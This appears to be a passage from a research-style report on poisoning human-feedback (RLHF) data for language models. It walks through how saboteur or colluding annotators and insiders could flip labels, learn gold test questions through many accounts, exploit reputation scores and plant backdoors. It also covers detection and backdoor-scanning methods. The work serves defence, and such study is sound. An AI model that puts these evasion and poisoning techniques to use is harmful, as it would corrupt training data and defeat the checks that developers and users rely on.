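A reputation score condenses an annotator's passes and failures into one number. A simple version comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who designed it for online trade. It treats the chance that someone will do well next time as unknown and describes it with a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values from 0 to 1. After $r$ passes and $s$ failures, the average of that curve is

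$$\text{score}=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

A newcomer's score starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.8 after seven passes and one failure. The curve narrows with more results, from a standard deviation of 0.12 after these eight to 0.01 after 700 passes and 100 failures.

A vendor could use the score to control access, for example by opening well-paid projects only to people above 0.9, or to weight votes, as the Dawid–Skene method does with its estimated accuracies. With weights of $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, one annotator at 0.9 outweighs five at 0.6.

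The exposed Scale AI documents mentioned earlier give some evidence of how a real vendor scores people. According to Ticong, spreadsheets listed contractors' personal Gmail addresses beside the labels "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks" and another "move all cheating taskers". Business Insider also found a list of nearly 1,000 people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned".

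These files suggest that at least some managers sorted people into a few rough categories by hand. A list of nearly 1,000 mistaken bans is serious for the workers, but it doesn't give an error rate, because nobody outside Scale knows how many bans were correct. The lists were also a security problem, because anyone who wanted to steal or rent a trusted account could have looked up who was "high quality" and written to them.

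### An attacker who flips only some labels

Suppose an annotator reverses 5% of labels at random and makes no other mistakes. The chance of passing 60 gold questions without a miss is

$$0.95^{60}=0.046$$

or 4.6%. So the saboteur will almost certainly miss something, with three misses on average. But an honest annotator who gets 5% of answers wrong has exactly the same record, and few vendors would dismiss someone for 57 correct answers out of 60.

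If every annotator gets 5% of questions wrong by mistake and a saboteur also flips 5% of labels, the saboteur's total error rate is 9.5%. To catch 80% of such saboteurs while wrongly accusing one honest annotator in a thousand, a vendor would need about 420 test questions per person. At 100 tasks a day, one in ten of them a test question, that would take 42 working days. Honest error rates also vary from person to person, so the real number would be higher. Under Figure Eight's pass mark of 70%, a saboteur with the same honest error rate could flip a quarter of all labels and still have roughly a 70% chance of passing a 60-question test.

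Gold questions do even less against someone who chooses which prompts to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr's simulated attacker adds SUDO to prompts, but the vendor supplies the gold questions, so none of them contains SUDO and the attacker can answer them all honestly. A rater who can't write prompts, and who flips labels only when a prompt mentions a certain company, is slightly more likely to be caught. If one prompt in 200 mentions the company and the gold set resembles the ordinary work, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 60 gold questions mentions it, and the rater would probably get only one wrong.

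Gold questions are chosen because their answers are certain, so they also miss labels flipped on close calls. The PoisonBench attacks on answer quality flipped labels of this kind, between answers that were about equally good. In the DPO experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, however, the most damaging flips were on pairs where a clean model strongly favoured the human choice, and Liu, Cai and colleagues pick gold questions in much the same way. A rater who flips the most damaging labels is therefore flipping those that most resemble gold questions. Sticking to close calls is safer but probably requires more flips.

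The Dawid–Skene method is also poor at detecting a targeted attacker. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time but reverses every label on one topic that makes up 1% of the work. Their overall accuracy falls only to 89.2%, and their vote on that topic still carries 96% of an honest rater's weight. Using several raters still protects the label, since two honest raters on the same pair will usually outvote the attacker. A vendor could also estimate accuracy separately for each topic, but it would have to guess the right topics and would have few labels per person on each.

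Second review is more promising because reviewers check the attacker's labels on ordinary work rather than answers to specially prepared questions. Suppose reviewers check a random 5% of all work.

| Corrupted items | Chance that reviewers see none of them |
|---|---|
| 22 written examples | 32% |
| 90 written examples | 1% |
| 212 preference pairs | 0.002% |

The counts come from the attacks described earlier. The reviewer also has to recognise that a label is dishonest. If an annotator prefers a reply that helps plan a crime, and the prompt ends in a strange word, the label is hard to excuse, but a preference for the longer of two safe replies looks like personal taste. A reviewer who objects may only correct the label, so the vendor would need to check the rest of that annotator's work after finding a suspicious label.

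### Learning which questions are tests

Gold questions stop working once annotators can recognise them. Checco and colleagues designed a browser plug-in that workers could use together to identify them. It makes a fingerprint of each task and sends it to a shared server, which counts how often the task has appeared. An ordinary task goes to only a few workers and a gold question goes to many, so the gold questions form a separate group with higher counts. The fingerprint still matches after small changes, so the plug-in can also recognise arithmetic questions that differ only in their numbers.

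They tested the idea on records from two real labelling jobs, simulating workers who answered carefully only when the plug-in marked a question as probable gold. Average accuracy on the gold questions always stayed above the 70% pass mark. In the larger job, with 76,183 judgements by 230 workers, accuracy fell by 4% and the work took about half as long. In some versions of the smaller job, it took only a fifth as long.

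These simulations assumed that every worker used the plug-in. If only 10% did, Checco and colleagues estimate that those workers would save almost no time. But an attacker with many accounts can learn the gold set faster by taking the entry quiz repeatedly, since it consists entirely of gold questions. Checco and colleagues' example job has 100 gold questions, and each quiz shows ten of them. Someone who takes the quiz under 40 names, the number of accounts Mugo said Outlier had blocked, has a 98.5% chance of seeing any particular gold question at least once. They could then answer the gold questions correctly, flip their labels on everything else and keep an excellent score.

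Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In an experiment with 244 people from 46 countries, Checco and colleagues gave some of them a plug-in that marked the gold questions. These workers spent more time on the marked questions, but their accuracy on the unmarked questions didn't fall, and overall accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. When the marks were unreliable, people worked much as they did without the plug-in. The participants knew that the employer had supplied the plug-in, which may have encouraged good behaviour, and the experiment gave them no reason to sabotage the data.

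The countermeasures are expensive or achieve little. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would make a job cost 54% more. Always showing the gold question that workers had seen least made no significant difference. Giving every worker new gold questions would solve the problem, if a company could afford it. For preference data, selecting the questions with a reward model might make this affordable, provided nobody has poisoned the reward model.

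### What a good record can hide

An annotator can earn a good reputation score by labelling thousands of easy pairs well, then corrupt a few hundred that matter. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) calls the equivalent in online markets a value-imbalance attack. It works because a score that counts every transaction equally barely falls after a few large frauds. In an early case on eBay, three men tried to sell a fake painting for 135,805 dollars. According to Jøsang and Ismail, two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving valuable transactions more weight. A vendor could likewise count a failure on a dangerous request more heavily than a failure on a recipe.

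They also suggest gradually forgetting old results. After 500 passes and then five failures, the ordinary score is still 0.988. If each new result reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, the same five failures lower the score from 0.92 to 0.58. But forgetting also helps the attacker recover, because 20 more passes bring the score back to 0.88.

Scores also take time to change. Sirur and Muller, in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, found in simulations that attackers do clearly better when news of their behaviour is delayed. If reviewers take five working days to check labels, an account submitting 100 a day can deliver 500 bad ones before its score falls. The vendor can prevent most of this harm by keeping new labels out of training until they have been reviewed.

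A banned attacker may be able to open a new account. The file-sharing service Kazaa gave new users an average rating so as not to penalise them. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012) describes how users took files without sharing any until their rating fell, then deleted their stored data and came back as new users. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick show that cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept worse treatment at first. For annotators, this could mean a trial period on work that the vendor doesn't use for training. The trial would burden every honest newcomer, and a patient attacker would have to complete it only once per account.

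Someone can skip the trial by buying an established account, whose score reflects the previous owner's work. A long record is especially useful because, as in the example of the 500 passes, it hides new failures.

Scores can also be too high because nobody has a reason to correct them. *AVeCQ* (2023) proposes an anonymous labelling system in which workers can check their own score updates. It notes that a worker will protest against a score that is too low but not one that is too high, so an employer and a worker could agree to inflate it. Annotation vendors face a similar risk if reviewers are friends with the people they review, or are the same people under other names.

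### Paying for truthful answers

Gold questions and expert reviews require somebody to know the right answer. Peer prediction needs no answer key, because it pays annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions. In an invented example, raters mark replies as "fine" or "harmful", and each rater calls 80% of them fine. Two honest raters both say "fine" on 68% of replies, both say "harmful" on 8%, and disagree on the other 24%.

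The simplest version, output agreement, pays a rater for each match with a randomly chosen colleague. This can reward lying. For example, if a rater thinks a reply is harmful but the colleague has only a 40% chance of agreeing, the rater earns more on average by calling it "fine".

Peer truth serum fixes this by paying more for matches on rare answers. The payment for a match is one divided by how common the answer is, or 1.25 for "fine" and 5 for "harmful". A rater who thinks a reply is harmful now expects $0.4\times5=2$ for saying so and $0.6\times1.25=0.75$ for saying "fine". Correlated agreement instead rewards matches on the same reply and subtracts matches between answers to different replies, so someone who says "fine" every time earns nothing.

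| What the two raters do | Output agreement | Peer truth serum | Correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.76 | 1.25 | 0.08 |
| One is honest and the other always says "fine" (the second one's pay) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both say "harmful" only when a reply contains a list | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.32 |

The last row shows how a group can profit from dishonest labels. One reply in five contains a list, which has nothing to do with harm, but raters who label replies by whether they contain a list always match each other. They earn more than honest raters under all three schemes. Peer prediction guarantees only that a rater earns the most by being honest when everyone else is honest. Under correlated agreement in this example, raters earn more by following the list rule once more than a fifth of them follow it. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) studies how to identify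 the best items even when most raters may be unreliable and colluding, which is a much harder problem than paying individuals correctly.

Under Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method from 2004, each rater gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than raters predicted. If raters expect 20% to say "harmful" and 30% do, "harmful" scores $\log(0.3/0.2)=0.41$ and "fine" scores $\log(0.7/0.8)=-0.13$. Raters also score higher for accurate predictions. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so that they expect their view to be more common than other people expect.

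These guarantees can fail when employers pay a bonus only above some threshold, as many do, because a rater may then prefer a small chance of a very high score to a better average. In the example, always saying "harmful" raises the chance of earning the top payment on a reply from 8% to 20% but lowers the average. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues designed a scheme that keeps honesty the best choice for anyone who wants a higher score, but the full guarantee covers only tasks with two possible answers.

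The classic peer prediction proofs also assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls this assumption unrealistic and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can replace it. Forty accounts run by one person would make the pool larger but not more diverse.

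Peer prediction may be more useful for finding annotators who copy from a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well workers' answers agree after accounting for answers that the company itself collected from language models. If two workers agree only where a chatbot's answer would predict it, they probably add little human judgement. The method works on multiple-choice labels, where there is no writing to inspect, and it detected low-effort cheating in real datasets.

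Recent proposals for preference data mostly try to get more effort out of annotators. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse a contract with basic pay and a bonus for doing well enough on gold questions. An annotator who knows roughly where the pass mark lies can save effort by staying just above it, so extra gold questions help less than ordinary statistics would suggest. Increasing them from 100 to 400 cuts the company's loss from not being able to observe quality by about 56%. Liu, Wang and colleagues find that pay which rises steadily with measured quality does better, with a reduction of about 75% for the same increase. (Both percentages come from the papers' formulas for large numbers of questions.)

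*Users as Annotators* (2025) adapts test questions for ordinary users rather than hired annotators. Its method shows a user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. It gives more weight to users who usually prefer the stronger model's answer and can filter out the rest. This could remove careless ratings from the kind of user feedback discussed earlier, but an attacker could evade it by voting sensibly on everything except the target topic.

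These contracts all assume that the annotator wants money and dislikes effort, and Liu, Wang and colleagues say that they don't assume bad intentions. A saboteur may be happy to do the work carefully and lose an occasional bonus. Strategyproof RLHF deals with people who care about the resulting model. It aims to prevent them from pulling the model closer to their own preferences by misreporting them, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this somewhat reduces the quality of the final model. It would discourage a rater from exaggerating a mild preference for short answers. It offers less protection against someone who wants the model to give harmful answers, because that person can report their preference truthfully.

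## Why are coordinated labelling attacks hard to detect?

Honest annotators disagree so often that a few false labels look like ordinary differences of opinion. Colluding annotators are even harder to find because they agree with one another, and many quality checks reward agreement.

### How often honest annotators agree

People don't even agree reliably with themselves. In an experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Where their first preference had been slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases.

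How often annotators agree depends on the task. Annotators for *ReFigBench* (2026) judged attempts to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, and agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one of them rated. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. They agreed more often on law and science than on art and daily life. In *TaP* (2025), agreement approached 80% on a sample of 300 prompts.

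One of the lowest agreement figures comes from MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different answers 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a separate answer. An earlier analysis, *Diverging Preferences* (2024), found that annotators preferred opposite responses in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, even after excluding pairs on which nobody had a strong preference.

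*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts agreed less when they compared systems of similar quality. Two replies from the same model are often close in quality, so a laboratory that collects comparisons of them should expect a lot of disagreement.

Some published agreement scores are much higher because the researchers calculated them after removing disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.89, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers had collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely.

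To turn agreement between two people into an error rate for one, suppose each pair has a reference answer, such as the verdict of a large expert panel. If each annotator independently differs from it with probability $e$, two annotators agree when both match it or both differ from it:

$$\text{agreement}=(1-e)^2+e^2$$

The 71.4% agreement on research reports then implies that each expert differs from the reference about 17% of the time, and the 59.1% agreement on scientific figures implies about 29%.

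### Catching one annotator

Suppose honest annotators differ from the reference 30% of the time, and a saboteur reverses a random 5% of their own labels. Some of those reversals turn a label that would have been wrong into a right one, so the saboteur's rate rises by less than five points:

$$e'=e+f(1-2e)=0.30+0.05\times0.40=0.32$$

Here $f$ is the share of labels reversed. The company has to tell 32% from 30% by comparing the annotator's labels with reference answers. The number of labels it must check is roughly

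$$n=\frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{e(1-e)}+z_\beta\sqrt{e'(1-e')}\right)^2}{(e'-e)^2}$$

The constant $z_\alpha$ depends on the accepted chance of flagging an honest person, and a 5% chance gives $z_\alpha=1.645$. The constant $z_\beta$ depends on the share of saboteurs the test should detect, and 80% gives $z_\beta=0.84$. With these values, the test requires about 3,300 labels.

If the company used that test on 1,000 honest annotators, it would accuse about 50 of them. A strict correction divides the test's 5% false-positive rate by 1,000, which keeps the chance of accusing even one honest annotator below 5%. This raises $z_\alpha$ to 3.89 and the number of labels the company must check to about 12,000 per annotator.

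| Honest annotators differ from the reference | Saboteur differs | Labels to check for one suspect | Labels to check for each of 1,000 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 180 | 590 |
| 17% | 20.3% | 840 | 3,000 |
| 30% | 32% | 3,300 | 12,000 |

An annotator who labels 100 pairs a day takes 120 working days to produce 12,000 labels. If reviewers check only 5% of that annotator's labels, they would need nearly ten years to check 12,000.

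The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the reference answers are right, that errors on different pairs are independent, and that every honest annotator differs from the reference exactly 30% of the time. The last assumption matters most. If honest rates varied with a standard deviation of three points, about one honest annotator in four would differ from the reference more than 32% of the time. No amount of checking could distinguish them from the saboteur by error rate alone.

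### What extra raters protect

The three-person majority votes described earlier can limit the damage without identifying anybody. If colluders make up a share $c$ of a large pool and the company assigns raters at random, they fill at least two of the three seats with probability

$$3c^2-2c^3$$

This is 2.8% when colluders form 10% of the pool and 21.6% when they form 30%.

But the colluders don't need two seats if an honest rater happens to vote with them. The next table assumes that colluders always vote for the wrong answer and that honest raters err on 5% of clear pairs and 30% of contested pairs.

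| Colluders in the pool | They fill at least two seats | Wrong majority on clear pairs | Wrong majority on contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.7% | 21.6% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 5.7% | 30.9% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 26.1% | 51.5% |

So on contested pairs, colluders who control 2.8% of the panels raise the share of wrong results by about nine percentage points.

Panels protect far less if annotators can choose their tasks, or skip tasks until a particular one appears. Colluders who do 10% of the work could then put two labels on each pair they target and control 15% of all pairs instead of 2.8%. They could also concentrate on pairs containing their trigger.

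When two of the three raters on a pair of responses collude, the honest third rater disagrees with the majority, so an agreement score marks the honest rater as the outlier. Quality control can make this worse. The vendor for *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3, discarded the work of raters who consistently had low agreement with others. This is sensible against careless raters, but colluders who control enough panels could use it to get honest raters' work discarded.

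Keeping only the judgements that agree most can let two colluders outvote three honest raters. HelpSteer3 uses a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Suppose three honest raters give −2, −1 and +1, and two colluders both give +2. The three closest scores are +2, +2 and +1, so the rule keeps those and records a clear preference for the second answer. The honest raters' scores alone would have shown a slight preference for the first.

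Many preference pairs are labelled by one person rather than a panel. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes one dataset with a single labeller for most comparisons. In PRISM, another public dataset, each conversation has one participant, and Jha notes that HelpSteer2 was published without annotator identities. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers chose in 2022 not to filter workers by agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller one with more checking.

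### Looking for groups instead of individuals

If a company knew which accounts were working together, it could test their labels as a single set. The 3,300 checks needed to catch a single saboteur would then be split across 20 accounts, or 165 each. But a pool of 1,000 accounts contains about $3\times10^{41}$ possible groups of 20, so the company needs some other reason to suspect a particular group.

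Shared mistakes are one possible clue to collusion. Two honest annotators who each differ from the reference 30% of the time agree on 58% of pairs. If two colluders agree in advance on 5% of their answers, their rate of agreement rises only to about 60%. Detecting that increase would take about 3,400 pairs that both had labelled. If 1,000 annotators each label 1,000 pairs, and each pair is randomly assigned to three of them, any two annotators share about two pairs. Random assignment therefore protects the labels but also removes most of the evidence of collusion.

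Spectral clustering looks for coordinated groups by examining all annotators at once. It arranges the labels in a table, with a row for each annotator and a column for each pair of responses, and subtracts the answer an average annotator would give. It then looks for the few patterns that explain most of what remains. Annotators who make the same errors follow the same pattern, and the method can connect two people who labelled no pairs in common through others who overlap with both. It works best when a group deviates on many pairs. A group that changes a few hundred labels on one rare topic leaves only a faint pattern.

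Devices and timing can be better evidence because they don't depend on opinions. Honest strangers rarely use the same computer or payment account. If two unrelated people each started work at a random time in an eight-hour day, they would start in the same five-minute window about one day in a hundred, so ten such days in a month would be suspicious. But flatmates share an internet address, and hundreds of people may log in together when a vendor releases new work, so vendors have to allow for innocent explanations. Forty recruits with their own homes, laptops and bank accounts would leave few traces of this kind.

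Sybil detection on graphs uses the links between accounts to find fake ones. It was developed for settings such as social networks, where a fraudster can create as many links as they like among fake accounts but struggles to get real people to link to them. Suppose 40 fake accounts have 400 links among themselves and only five to honest accounts. Someone who starts at a fake account and follows links at random will still be among the fakes after ten steps about 94% of the time. Random walks that start from a trusted account likewise seldom reach the fakes, so a company can treat accounts that these walks rarely visit as suspect.

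Annotators have no comparable network of friends. A vendor could use referrals as links, but an attacker can gain many links to honest workers by persuading them to refer a few accounts. Links between annotators who labelled the same pair of responses are not evidence of trust, because the vendor assigned the pairs.

### When most raters are dishonest

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, by Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, considers a much worse situation, in which most raters may be dishonest, collude, and know exactly how honest raters behave. The company doesn't know who is honest, but it can carefully judge a small number of items itself. The paper proves that this can be enough to recover most of the good items.

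The company needs its own ratings when honest raters are in the minority. Dishonest raters could copy the honest group's whole pattern of ratings but attach it to the wrong items. Both groups would then look equally consistent, and no one could tell from their ratings alone which was right.

The method relies on honest raters forming one large group that ranks items in roughly the same way. If honest raters make up at least a share $\alpha$ of all raters, there can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size. With 20% honest raters, for example, the company has at most five groups to test against its own ratings.

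Finding those groups is difficult because two raters will usually have no items in common. Let $A_{ij}$ be the rating that rater $i$ gave item $j$, with a zero where there is none. The algorithm fills in a new table $M$ in which an entry near 1 means that item $j$ is among that rater's best. With $n$ raters and $m$ items, and the best share $\beta$ of items as the target, it solves

$$\max_M\ \sum_{i,j}A_{ij}M_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le M_{ij}\le1,\quad \sum_jM_{ij}\le\beta m,\quad \lVert M\rVert_*\le\frac{2}{\alpha\varepsilon}\sqrt{\alpha\beta nm}$$

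The sum is larger when $M$ selects items that the raters scored highly. The limit on each row stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving top marks to half of the items. The last condition limits the nuclear norm, which is small when most rows follow a few common patterns. This makes the algorithm fill the gaps in one rater's row with information from similar raters. The loss of quality that the company will accept is $\varepsilon$.

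The company then rates a few random items and scores every row of $M$ against those ratings. It averages the best-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of rows and turns that average into a final list of items.

A few trusted ratings can be enough to identify the honest group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 raters are honest and the rest form four equal groups, each following its own false ranking. The company judges 50 items as good or bad. On average, the honest group's ranking matches those judgements on 40 items, while each false ranking, being unrelated to them, matches on 25. The chance that a false ranking will match as well as the honest one is less than 1%.

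The theorem gives the work required, ignoring a fixed multiplier that it doesn't specify. With about as many items as raters, each rater has to judge on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4}$$

items, and the company has to judge on the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Neither number grows with the size of the workforce. There is then at least a 99% chance that the list's average quality is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the best possible list.

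Halving the accepted loss, $\varepsilon$, multiplies the raters' share of the work by 16, and halving the share of honest raters multiplies it by eight. If the target is the best half of the items, 90% of raters are honest and the company accepts a loss of 10%, the formula gives about 27,000 items per rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say that a better method could probably reduce this number, but that the company's share of the work is already close to the minimum.

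The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- Honest raters make their mistakes independently.
- They broadly share the company's view of which items are better, though some can be harsher than others.
- The company assigns items at random.
- It makes its own ratings after everyone else has finished, so that dishonest raters can't adapt to them.

The guarantee covers only average quality, which is its main limitation against backdoors. Dishonest raters could rate 99.5% of items honestly and approve poisoned ones in the remaining 0.5%, about the share that some of the attacks described earlier needed. Ruling that out would require $\varepsilon$ below 0.005, which raises the theoretical work per rater to billions of items. The result is more useful against people who approve large amounts of rubbish, such as a ring of graders approving one another's example answers.

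### Honest groups also err together

The assumption that annotators make mistakes independently often fails in practice. People who share a language, religion or political view will tend to disagree with the majority on the same pairs, which is the pattern that collusion detectors look for. Working conditions can have a similar effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that they could distort labels systematically, so labels from a tired night shift might look coordinated.

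HelpSteer3 contains a group pattern that probably has nothing to do with sabotage. Annotators managed by Scale AI mostly gave firm preferences, while those managed by a second vendor, Translated, gave more hesitant ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors trained people differently or that one set of prompts was easier. An algorithm searching for coordinated groups might therefore just sort annotators by vendor.

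Annotators can also disagree because they differ in expertise. Jha took the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowd workers still chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. If experts were a small part of a larger pool, a filter based on agreement could remove them, even though the laboratory had paid extra for their judgments.

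Majority voting treats an honest minority the same way as a group of colluders. Suppose one annotator in ten speaks a dialect in which a certain reply contains a slur, and nobody else recognises it. On random panels of three, those annotators would have a majority only 2.8% of the time, the same as colluders who make up a tenth of the pool. The model would learn that the reply is harmless, even though the minority is right.

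The choice of which annotators to remove can change many labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, filtered out the annotators who answered most inconsistently. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many inconsistent answers aren't genuine preferences, but a laboratory that filters by consistency is still partly deciding what its model will treat as harmful.

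A gentler response is to investigate before removing anyone. In *TASTE* (2026), five designers judged AI-generated graphics, and the same designer was in the pair that disagreed most on each of five aspects of appearance. The paper suggests giving such a person's answers less weight or collecting a second set of labels, instead of excluding them. A company suspicious of a whole group could also recruit new people from the same community. The new people should give similar answers if the group's answers reflect an honest cultural difference, but not if the group agreed on them in a private chat.

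Recent research on cheating in preference data has focused on a simpler problem than sabotage. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that looks for annotators copying from a chatbot, and tested it on MultiPref by replacing some real annotators with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The method scored an honest annotator above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods, including Dawid and Skene's.

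Even 85% would cause many false accusations. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of cheats would mean flagging about 27% of honest annotators. The method can sometimes work with chatbot answers to only a fifth of the questions. Someone who first forms an honest opinion and then decides when to lie is harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues say that catching arbitrary strategies may require checking many labels against known answers.

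### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

The data filters described earlier mostly did badly too, so a laboratory may also want to examine the trained model. The laboratory won't know the trigger, but it has the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three properties of backdoored models. These models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so prompting them with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation can make them repeat parts of those examples. When a trigger appears, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner extracts memorised text, cuts it into possible triggers and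 ranks them by these signs.

A scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code, whose output varies.

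A backdoor like Rando and Tramèr's would probably be harder for this scanner to detect. A model that obeys any harmful request gives a different answer each time, and Microsoft says varied outputs are more difficult for the scanner. A model trained with PPO also learns from its own replies, so there may be less poisoned text to extract from it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a newer method, tested on two small models, that analyses the weights without running the model. It identified part of the exact trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. An attacker who controlled the training could hide the backdoor from this method without weakening it, and the method then found 0 of 16. Annotators don't have that control, so the first result is more relevant here, but an insider who runs the training might have it.

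*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect model with a clean public model trained to imitate its internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts don't contain the trigger, the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models should differ most on prompts related to that behaviour. One of the suspect models had a backdoor that responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter, and ordinary questions about Harry Potter stood out clearly in the comparison.

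All eight backdoored models stood out, including two whose makers had poisoned the preference data. For those two, the trigger was an arbitrary string of characters, so no similar prompt could lead an investigator to it. Harmful requests did rank highly, but normal differences in how the two models refuse could explain some of that. The method ranks suspicious topics for a person to investigate rather than classifying the whole model, so it has no simple false-alarm rate. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

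They also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by penalising unusual activity during training, and concluded that this couldn't work without sacrificing the backdoor. But an attacker might accept the trade-off in one version, where the related topic fell from first to 31st out of 518 and the backdoor still worked on 48% of the prompts meant to trigger it.

A more direct approach is to try possible triggers one by one. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in *ToxScreen*. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried every entry on about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Methods that used the model's gradients to search for the trigger never found it.

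This is close to a best case, because the defenders knew which behaviour to look for and their list of candidate tokens already included the trigger. Testing each token on the list takes 3.6 million replies, but testing every two-token combination would take about 86 billion. The search also produced false alarms on weakly protected models. On one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the answer, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues found that measuring how each token affects the model's parameters could remove most of these false alarms.

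Developers can instead watch for triggers while people use the model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that, on one set of backdoored language models, a detector ranked triggered inputs as more suspicious than ordinary ones about 99% of the time. But triggers would be extremely rare in real use. If one message in a million contained a trigger and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary messages, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each message that contained a trigger.

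None of these searches helps when the attack has no trigger, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out for poisoned coding models. Annotators who jointly favour longer answers, or kinder descriptions of one company, don't create a trigger that a search could find.

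## What can staff at a vendor or laboratory do, and what limits them?

Staff at a vendor or laboratory can change far more feedback data than an annotator can, with much less work. The main protections are to prevent anyone from making such changes alone and to keep records that nobody can edit without being detected. Hackers have copied data from a vendor, and employees have tampered with AI systems, but there is no public evidence that anyone in these cases altered human feedback.

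### What a senior position is worth

Suppose the lead on a project with 10,000 contractors adds a sentence to the guidelines: "If two answers about money are equally correct, prefer the one that names a specific provider." Each contractor labels 100 pairs a day, and the new sentence changes the label on one pair in 200. That makes 5,000 changed labels a day, while a single annotator who reversed every label would change 100. Comparing annotators wouldn't reveal the change, but a colleague or the laboratory might read the guidelines and question the sentence. They would be less likely to notice the same advice in a Slack reply.

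A reviewer can slant a dataset without adding a single false label. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer an answer that mentions a drug's side effects and 30% prefer one that leaves them out. A reviewer who handles all the pairs on this subject passes every label of the second kind but only a share $k$ of the first. The share of surviving labels that favour leaving out the side effects is then

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7k}$$

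If $k$ is 0.3, this comes to 59%, so the reward model learns to score the answer without the warning higher. Annotators whose work kept failing might complain, but they might also assume they had misunderstood the guidelines.

A data engineer can do the most with the least effort. A short script can swap the chosen and rejected answers wherever the prompt contains a certain word. It could reverse 2,127 labels, the number reversed in Rando and Tramèr's 5% attack, in about a second. The engineer could also change only the copy that the training run reads and leave the archive unchanged.

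In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI were training GPT-2 on human ratings when a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The team had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so overnight the model learned to produce mostly sexually explicit text. They noticed the next morning because the mistake affected everything the model wrote. A reversal confined to one subject would be much harder to notice.

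### A platform that reverses one subject

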